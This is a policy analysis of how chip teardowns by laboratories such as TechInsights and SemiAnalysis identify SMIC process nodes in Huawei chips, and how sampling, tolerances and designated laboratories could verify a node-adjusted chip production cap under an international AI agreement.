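AI accelerators are harder for a laboratory to get than phones, which it can buy in a shop. Accelerators go mainly to data centres, as cards or as parts of larger systems, so a laboratory has to find an owner willing to part with one. Huawei's Ascend 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's report on the company's roadmap, and has since appeared in an accelerator card, the Atlas 350. No laboratory seems to have published a teardown of the 950PR by early December, eight months after that quarter ended.

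Teardowns of the older Ascend chips provide less evidence about speed. TechInsights didn't say when the 910C reached its laboratory or where the chip came from. It completed its work on the 910B in 2024, but the public learned that it had attributed the chip to TSMC only because people who knew of the report spoke to Bloomberg. A subscriber or a government may therefore know about a chip long before the public does, and the same could be true of the 950PR now.

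Some delays reflect a lack of interest. TechInsights published its floorplan study of the original Ascend 910 five years after the chip came out, when the 910B had given people a reason to look back at it.

The laboratory work shouldn't take much longer for an accelerator than for a phone chip. An accelerator's package may hold several large dies that each need their own cuts, but this should add days, not months.

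### How closely the laboratories agree

N+3 is the only SMIC process on which two laboratories have published findings from their own samples. Both laboratories concluded that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on a successor to N+2, and that this process is less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Readers who haven't bought TechInsights' figures can't compare them with the dimensions SemiAnalysis published. Ahmad and Wagner knew what TechInsights had concluded six months earlier, so their work confirms the finding but was not a blind test.

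The published teardown evidence for N+2 comes from effectively one laboratory. Ahmad and Wagner write that they relied on Kurnal's photograph of the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip, and had not taken the chip apart themselves. Readers without TechInsights' paid report can check only part of what hvpc copied from it. TechInsights' public description of the Kirin 9000s matches hvpc's copy on die size and cell design but doesn't give the gate pitch or the M2 pitch.

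Die photographs provide a rough check on those figures. A logic cell that is a fixed number of gate pitches wide should take up 18% less area on N+3 (57 × 228 nm per gate pitch) than on N+2 (63 × 252 nm). Ahmad and Wagner compared the processor cores in the Kirin 9020 and 9030 and found that the middle core, whose architecture had hardly changed, was about 22% smaller in the 9030. They attribute most of this to the process and the rest to a better layout.

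If hvpc's figures were wrong and N+2's cells were really 10% smaller than reported, the change of process would have shrunk the core by only about 9%, and the new layout would have had to account for more than half of the reduction. That is possible, but much less plausible than the published dimensions being correct.

Density figures can differ even when the measurements agree. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre if the formula uses 32 transistors per flip-flop, and 119.9 million if it uses 36. A reader who finds 113 in one article and 120 in another can't tell whether the laboratories' measurements disagree unless both state their formula.

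### Where errors came from

Very few of the known errors are measurement errors. Nobody has publicly shown a gate pitch or cell height from either laboratory to be wrong. The two known discrepancies, the high reading of N6's M2 pitch and the second die area for the Kirin 9000s, would not have changed a process's class. Outsiders would have trouble spotting a mistake in dimensions hidden behind a paywall, so this record is only limited reassurance.

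Classification errors are more common, and many come from confusion over names. In 2022 SemiAnalysis called the MinerVa chip's process N+2, while TechInsights called it N+1. Ahmad and Wagner now use N+1 when they refer to that SemiAnalysis article, so the disagreement is over. But the article is still online, and a reader could easily apply its claims to the Kirin 9000s process, which is about 5% denser. If an agreement listed processes by name, it would be wise to include a reference chip and a set of dimensions for each one.

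TechInsights was initially cautious about the node class, writing in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* only that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology".

TechInsights described N+3 less consistently. On December 11, 2025, it called the process significantly less scaled than the leading 5 nm processes. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. Based on the December 11 finding, heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* concluded that N+3 was most comparable to improved 7 nm processes such as TSMC's N7, but the article's introduction said that N+3 approached 5 nm.

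Both descriptions are defensible under the density formula, which puts N+3 about halfway between N7 and N5. N+3 is 25% denser than N7, and N5 is 21% denser than N+3. Bùi's treatment of N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6 is harder to defend, because N+2 is 14% less dense than N6 and closer to N7.

Misidentifying a chip's manufacturer matters most when judging what a country can make for itself. Tom's Hardware reported a belief that SMIC had made the Ascend 910B's main die, but this was wrong for the sample that TechInsights opened. Notebookcheck writes that Huawei reportedly used a shell company to obtain enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. Anyone who credited those dies to SMIC would have greatly overestimated China's own output. The speculation about the Kirin 9006C also wrongly credited SMIC with a 5 nm chip that TSMC had made.

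The remaining errors are dimensions or densities that people inferred without cutting the chip. Many people on social media assumed that the Kirin 9000s matched TSMC's N7+, at about 114 million transistors per square millimetre. N+2's dimensions give 98 million when counted the same way, with 36 transistors per flip-flop, so the guess was 16% too high. A rumour on the Chinese network Weibo put N+3 at 125 million, about 10% above Ahmad and Wagner's result. Tom's Hardware also wrongly inferred that N+3 had barely changed the gate pitch.

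Laboratories can also draw conclusions that go beyond the chips they examined. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues from the Kirin 9030 teardown that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields (the share of dies that work) will be too low on such large dies. The basic reasoning is sound. If defects fall at random and a hypothetical 60% of 140 mm² dies escape them, only about 9% of 666 mm² dies will. But a teardown doesn't reveal the real yield, and designers can switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the die. The forecast could be right, but it deserves less confidence than a teardown result.

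### How much the record can prove

TechInsights has attributed six of the chips in the table to a foundry: the MinerVa chip, the Kirin 9000s, 9006C and 9030, and the Ascend 910B and 910C. No later evidence contradicts these findings. The two Ascend chips contain the same TSMC die, which leaves five separate tests. Even if all five answers are correct, five tests are too few to establish a low error rate. A laboratory that named the wrong foundry 45% of the time would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

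The real error rate is probably far lower, because the physical evidence is good and some of the findings have outside support, most clearly TSMC's acceptance of the Ascend finding. But the five dies are not a random sample. TechInsights chose them because customers and governments cared about the answer, and in most cases only TSMC and SMIC were serious candidates. An inspector might face a chip without that background.

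The public record omits mistakes that a laboratory corrects before publication or that only paying customers see. A blind test would measure accuracy better. Someone would send several laboratories unmarked chips from known processes, including close relatives such as N7 and N7P, and score their answers. No such test of node or foundry identification on advanced chips appears to have been published.

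### The laboratories behind the findings

For years, nearly all detailed public findings about SMIC's advanced processes came from TechInsights. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first public report from its own laboratory, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) places in Hillsboro, Oregon. The report gave N+3's main dimensions, although SemiAnalysis kept its analysis of the materials and manufacturing steps for subscribers. Publishing the dimensions matters more for accuracy than having a second laboratory, because anyone can now check the density calculation and look for inconsistencies.

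The two companies are competitors, so their claims about each other need some caution. Ahmad and Wagner say that TechInsights has had almost no credible competition for decades, that its private equity owners are selling it, and that it has invested too little in equipment. Tom's Hardware names Oakley Capital and CVC Growth among TechInsights' backers and notes that nobody has officially confirmed a sale. A sale could affect what TechInsights examines and how much of that work the public sees.

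The smaller sources do useful work but aren't fully independent of the larger ones or of each other. Kurnal's photographs appear in Ahmad and Wagner's report and in accounts of the Kirin 9050 Pro, the Ascend 910B and the Kunpeng 930. Several articles that agree about a chip may therefore rely on the same photograph.

A second source would help most with AI accelerators. SemiAnalysis says its main clients want work on data-centre hardware, and it has announced future teardowns of Ascend chips. Any laboratory that does this work also risks a reaction from China. According to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025. The company still obtained and opened a new Huawei phone two months later. Ascend accelerators are much harder to buy, so the listing may hinder teardowns of them more.

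## Using teardowns to check a node-adjusted cap

A commercial laboratory opens whatever chips it can buy and reports what it finds. An inspectorate enforcing a node-adjusted cap would instead check declarations. Each country would state which process it used for each chip, and the inspectorate would have to determine whether that was true of a whole year's production. No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to use a node-adjusted cap, so there is no ready-made procedure for these checks, but most of the methods needed exist in proposals for other limits and in the laboratories that serve chemical and nuclear arms control.

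### What proposals for AI agreements say about chip production

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three include inspections of chip factories, and two would cap production. The proposals' numerical thresholds are based on the operations used to train a model or the computing speed of a group of chips, and none weights silicon by process node.

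One of the two proposals with a production cap is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft uses a node only to define advanced chips, which are those made at 28 nm or better. It measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, or multiples of an Nvidia H100's speed, because its drafters consider operations per second a chip's most relevant feature. A council led by the United States and China could limit how many AI chips are made each year, and an inspector could enforce that limit without knowing the node.

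A teardown could still be useful under such a treaty. The draft also restricts research into better chip manufacturing, and a chip made on a new, denser process would be evidence that the research had continued. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names "independent teardown analysis" as one way to check whether new chips are advancing. Scher lists it as an example in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms and does not give a procedure.

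Other authors propose examining chips for different reasons. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors check whether a few randomly selected chips contain the control mechanisms in the approved design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose imaging security chips in great detail and comparing them with the expected design.

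These checks are much harder than identifying a node. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists matching a scanned chip layout to its design code as an open research problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about destructive testing. It cites a framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who place such testing in the highest level of assurance and consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". But that level also includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Commercial laboratories already do node teardowns, so this narrower task is technically feasible, though the organisation for it is missing.

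### What a country would declare

For each chip model, the country would list every die in the package, with its outline, foundry, factory and process. It would declare dimensions that a laboratory can check, including the gate pitch, the height of each type of logic cell and the area of the smallest SRAM cell. It would also hand over a few reference dies for the laboratories to compare with their samples.

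The draft treaty already requires a register of AI chips in large clusters that records their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and is updated at least every 90 days. A node-adjusted cap could use the same register with these extra entries for each die.

If two foundries make the same model, the country should declare each source separately and the inspectorate should sample each one. Otherwise the inspectorate may miss the smaller source. If one foundry made 95% of a model's chips and another made 5%, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 23% chance of containing none from the smaller source. This is a realistic concern because units sold as the Ascend 910B or 910C may contain dies from either TSMC or SMIC.

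### Drawing the samples

Once the country has submitted the serial numbers for a batch, it should no longer be able to change the list. The inspectorate would then choose chips using random numbers that both sides had contributed to, so that neither could steer the choice. Aarne and Petrie include compromising the random selection among the steps an attacker would have to take to get altered chips past an inspection. A factory that knew in advance which chips would be opened could make only those chips correctly.

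Inspectors would photograph each chosen chip and put it in a sealed container. X-rays taken before and after transport would show whether the outlines of the dies inside had changed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites nuclear inspectors' tamper-evident seals as a precedent for detailed hardware inspection.

The inspectorate could take samples at the factory, before shipping or in a data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking at chips midway through production. A node check would be possible as soon as a wafer has its gates, because the gate pitch is then visible. The cell height is easier to establish once the lowest wiring is in place.

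When inspectors sample at the factory, one die can represent its whole wafer, because all the dies on a wafer go through the same process together. If the inspectors choose a die that failed its electrical tests, the factory loses nothing it could have sold. Sampling finished packages costs more but also covers what happens after the wafer leaves the factory, such as a packaging company using a die from somewhere else.

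Data centres could supply broken or surplus AI chips for teardown. Under the draft treaty, these chips still count as working until officials certify their destruction. An inspectorate could section some of them before certifying that they have been destroyed. They wouldn't be a random sample of current production, but they could reveal a false declaration from several years earlier.

### How many chips to open

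Suppose that a share *f* of the chips in a batch don't match the declaration. One random sample misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* samples all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared die, that second probability has to be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

The answer hardly depends on batch size, as long as the sample is a small part of the batch. The table also shows how many extra transistors the country would gain by declaring N+2 while making some of the chips on a denser process.

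| Share of chips undeclared | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Extra transistors if made on N+3 | Extra transistors if made on N5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 22% | 48% |
| 10% | 29 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The top row is the simplest case. Suppose the cap again allows 1,000,000 weighted square millimetres a year, with a weight of 1 for 100 million transistors per square millimetre. N+2 has a density of 92.8 million, so a country that declares it may make 2,155 dies of 500 mm². If it actually makes them on N+3, at 113.4 million, the dies together have room for 122 trillion transistors instead of 100 trillion. Had it declared N+3, it could have made only 1,763 dies. But every chip is misdeclared, so the first teardown that identifies the node correctly will reveal the false declaration.

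Misdeclaring a small share is harder to detect but gains the country little. Finding a 1% share takes ten times as many samples as finding a 10% share, but if that 1% is made on N+3, the excess is only 0.2% of the allowance, which is less than the error in the density measurement. The drafters should therefore decide how large an excess matters and calculate the number of samples from that. To catch an excess of 2%, an inspectorate needs 32 samples if the likely undeclared process is N+3 and 71 if it is N5.

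*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger checks for chips whose compromise would matter most. For a node-adjusted cap, this could mean taking 59 samples a year of a large AI accelerator and only a few of a phone processor.

Larger samples also make false alarms more likely. If a laboratory wrongly reports a mismatch for 1% of correctly declared chips, an inspectorate that opens 29 chips from a compliant country has a 25% chance of finding at least one apparent violation. If it opens 299, the chance is 95%.

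Infrared photographs could reduce the number of chips that have to be cut. Cells on N+2 and N+3 differ in width and height by almost 10%, so a design moved from one process to the other needs a new layout. The blocks of logic and memory would probably differ in size or position, and an infrared camera can show this if the back of the die is accessible. After a teardown had classified one chip, inspectors could photograph several hundred more and section those that looked different. Matching photographs wouldn't prove that the process was the same, so inspectors would also need to section a random sample.

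### Tolerances and disputes

The laboratories need to know in advance how far a measurement may differ from the declaration. N+3's gate pitch and cell height are both 9.5% smaller than N+2's. A 3% tolerance on each would allow for ordinary errors and still leave a wide gap between the two processes.

If the inspectorate only set a tolerance on each dimension separately, a foundry could make both dimensions 3% smaller than declared and increase the density by 6% without failing either test. The inspectorate should therefore also set a tolerance on the product of the two dimensions. A chip with larger dimensions than declared has fewer transistors than the cap assumes, so the inspectorate can ignore the difference unless it suggests that the laboratory sampled a different cell library.

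An analyst can also distinguish N+2 from N+3 without relying on the microscope's scale, by counting the thin M0 wires between a cell's power rails in a single cut across the fins. According to Ahmad and Wagner, N+2 cells have four of these wires and N+3 cells have five. If the count and the measured cell height indicate different processes, the laboratory should make another cut before it reports anything.

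Each side could nominate one laboratory. A cross-section uses only a sliver of the die, so both laboratories could test the same chip, one after the other. Requiring both to report a mismatch makes a false alarm less likely. If each laboratory wrongly reports a mismatch 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so for only one correctly declared chip in 10,000. Across 299 samples, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 3%. The errors won't be fully independent if both laboratories use the same faulty reference chip or measuring software.

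If the laboratories disagreed, they would exchange images and run the agreed software on both sets. This should resolve many disagreements, such as those caused by one laboratory cutting through memory or a faster type of cell. If it didn't, a third laboratory that both sides had accepted before the dispute would make a fresh cut in the rest of the die.

A country might also refuse to hand over a sample. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a country that expected to fail the test would be better off withholding the chip.

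The laboratories can determine what is in the die, but others must decide what to do about it. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto decisions of the technical body, so a finding against either of them could stall. The draft partly addresses this by having both countries run their own verification in parallel, so a laboratory report would at least give the other side evidence to act on.

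### Lessons from chemical and nuclear laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses designated laboratories. When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send a sample away, at least two of these laboratories must analyze it. To be designated, a laboratory must get nearly perfect grades in three consecutive proficiency tests. In each test, it has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals in a set of samples and report the results.

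An inspectorate for chips could require a laboratory to pass a blind test of this kind before appointing it. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, the laboratory would have to classify 59 unmarked dies in a row correctly, by the same calculation as for the number of samples. The inspectorate could spread the test over several years by mixing known chips in with the real samples, without telling the laboratory which were which.

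The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, also relies on random sampling. It publishes target values for the accuracy of each type of measurement, comparable to agreed tolerances on a gate pitch. It bases its target times for detecting a diversion on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. The targets are one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium.

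The IAEA uses other evidence besides laboratory results. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares three kinds of information: what the state declares, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports and trade data. The agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. For a chip cap, the equivalents could be the foundry's records, the inspectorate's samples, and commercial teardowns of chips bought on the open market. The teardowns would be valuable because the declaring country has no part in choosing the samples.

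### How many chips ship before a result

The deadline for a node check can likewise depend on how much harm a delay could do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, puts Huawei's production capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year, or about 3,850 a week. Suppose an inspectorate takes a week to collect and transport a sample and two weeks to section and measure it, and the second laboratory takes another week to confirm the result. About 15,400 more chips would ship in those four weeks.

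This is a limited problem under an annual cap. If every chip made in those four weeks used N+3 instead of the declared N+2, the excess would be 22% of four weeks' production, or 1.7% of a year's allowance. The inspectorate could deduct it from the next year's allowance. After three months the excess would be 5.5% of a year's allowance, which the inspectorate could still recover if the country stayed in the agreement, but the deduction would not deter a country that planned to leave.

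The inspectorate could also hold each batch until it had a first result. The draft treaty requires approval, and at least 14 days' notice, before anyone moves AI chips. At Huawei's supposed rate of production, two weeks' output is about 7,700 chips. If the inspectorate spread 59 samples a year over 26 such batches, it would open two or three chips from each. Even one sample would expose a batch made entirely on the wrong process. If 5% of the year's chips were misdeclared, the 59 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

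Two or three chips per batch shouldn't overload a laboratory. Foundries expect results from their own cross-sections within about a day. If one microscope examined one sample each working day, 29 samples would take about six weeks, 59 about 12 weeks, and 299 more than a year. A first report on two or three chips within two weeks is therefore plausible for a process the laboratory already knows. A new process would take longer, because the laboratories would first have to agree on its reference dimensions.

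Laboratories don't generally publish their fees, but the price of the destroyed chips gives a minimum cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, 29 chips would cost $0.9 million, 59 would cost $1.8 million and 299 would cost $9.3 million. Using dies that had failed their electrical tests would avoid most of this cost. Even if all 59 were working chips, they would be only 0.03% of a production run of 200,000.

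### Why somebody also has to count

A teardown can classify the chip examined, and a date code may suggest when it was packaged, but a teardown can't show how many more the factory made. For a cap, this uncertainty about production volume is larger than any uncertainty about the node. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The upper figure is 2.6 times the lower one, while misdeclaring N+3 as N+2 changes the number of transistors by a factor of only 1.22.

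Random sampling also covers only the chips on the list. If a factory diverts some of its output before anyone records it, the remaining chips may all match their declarations. An inspectorate therefore needs another way to check how many chips the factory made.

| Question | Teardown | Foundry records | Inspectors at the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which process made this die? | Answers it from the silicon | Give the foundry's account | Can watch the production line |
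| Which factory made it? | Uncertain if factories share a process | Give the foundry's account | Can trace wafers on site |
| How many dies were made? | Can't tell | Give a total to check | Can count wafers |
| Does an undeclared factory exist? | Only if one of its chips turns up | Unlikely to show it | Only if they know where to look |

Foundry records would let the inspectorate compare the number of wafers with the number of dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910B's main die, so 200,000 such dies would take at least 2,500 wafers, and more because some dies are defective. The comparison depends on the foundry reporting defects honestly. If it records half its dies as scrap when only 40% are, it has 20% more good dies than it reports. That gain is almost as large as the gain from declaring N+3 chips as N+2, and teardowns of the declared chips would not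 reveal it. Inspectors would have to count the scrapped dies and watch them being destroyed.

Better record-keeping would help. SEMI, a chip industry association, describes a digital record that follows each device from raw wafer to finished product, with cryptographic signatures linking the design files and manufacturing data to the silicon. A signature shows who made a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record is accurate. A teardown can test part of the record by checking whether a die with a given serial number has the dimensions of the process listed for it.

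Scher and Thiergart propose inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at chip factories, partly to check a factory's claimed capacity. They think this could be in place within a year, but they assume strong political will and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The hypothetical plan in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds monitoring at the factory gates and accounts of both chipmaking machines and chips.

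Gate monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could monitor the exits of certain former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are much smaller and harder to recognise, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspectors monitoring the gates of a chip factory would therefore also have to count wafers inside.

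The amount of this work depends on the number of factories. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, partly because they would have fewer sites to monitor. SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to HLMC makes the supply chain less concentrated. Ahmad and Wagner expect the spread of SMIC's methods to benefit other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. Each new factory would need its own inspectors, and the count at each site would matter more because a teardown can't reliably distinguish a licensee's chips from SMIC's.

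### Access to chips and laboratories

An inspectorate couldn't rely on buying accelerators in a shop, so the agreement would have to give it the right to take them from factories and data centres. The agreement would also have to specify who may receive the chips. TechInsights has the longest public record of analysing SMIC's processes, but Chinese organisations are currently forbidden to work with it.

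China added TechInsights and its branches to its unreliable entity list on October 9, 2025. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed companies may not engage in China-related imports or exports or make new investments in China. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and this explicitly includes giving them data or sensitive information. A Chinese foundry therefore couldn't legally give TechInsights a reference die or the dimensions of a process.

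Digital Policy Alert's *China* identifies the order as Announcement No. 10 of 2025 and lists it as in force. Global Trade Alert's *China* reports that nine TechInsights subsidiaries are among the listed companies and shows no revocation date.

When it listed TechInsights and other organisations, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. Any foreign laboratory whose findings supported export controls could face the last accusation, so an agreement would need to exempt its designated laboratories from such lists. China would probably also want at least one of those laboratories to be in China.

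SemiAnalysis could be another candidate, since it accepts commissions for custom teardowns and has already earned revenue from analysing data-centre chips. But both SemiAnalysis and TechInsights sell technical findings to the industry, and their customers may include competitors of the company under inspection. A designated laboratory would have to keep treaty work separate from that business, or do no other teardown work.

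### Protecting trade secrets

The images needed to establish a node reveal much more than the node. Ahmad and Wagner got N+3's dimensions from cross-sections, and they used the same cross-sections to infer how SMIC prints its fins and what its next two processes might look like. SMIC and Huawei would have good reason to object if an inspectorate gave such images to their rivals.

The inspectorate could limit what it learns by restricting the cuts to agreed areas of ordinary logic and memory and not analysing the materials. Laboratories could report only the gate pitch, the cell height, the M0 wire count and a few other agreed measurements, and keep the images under seal. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image file at the time of the measurement. If a dispute later required the images, both sides could confirm that nobody had altered them.

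Several proposals would restrict who sees the evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strong information security. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification bodies and sharing data in ways that protect privacy. The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, and Krawec thinks that AI developers would be more willing to declare their hardware if they had the same protection.

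Secrecy makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check a density without the dimensions used to calculate it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the gate pitch and cell height for each chip model and keep the images confidential. Commercial laboratories already sell those dimensions for chips they can buy, so publishing them would reveal little about a phone processor. It would reveal more about an accelerator that no outside laboratory had opened, and the country would have to accept that as part of the agreement.
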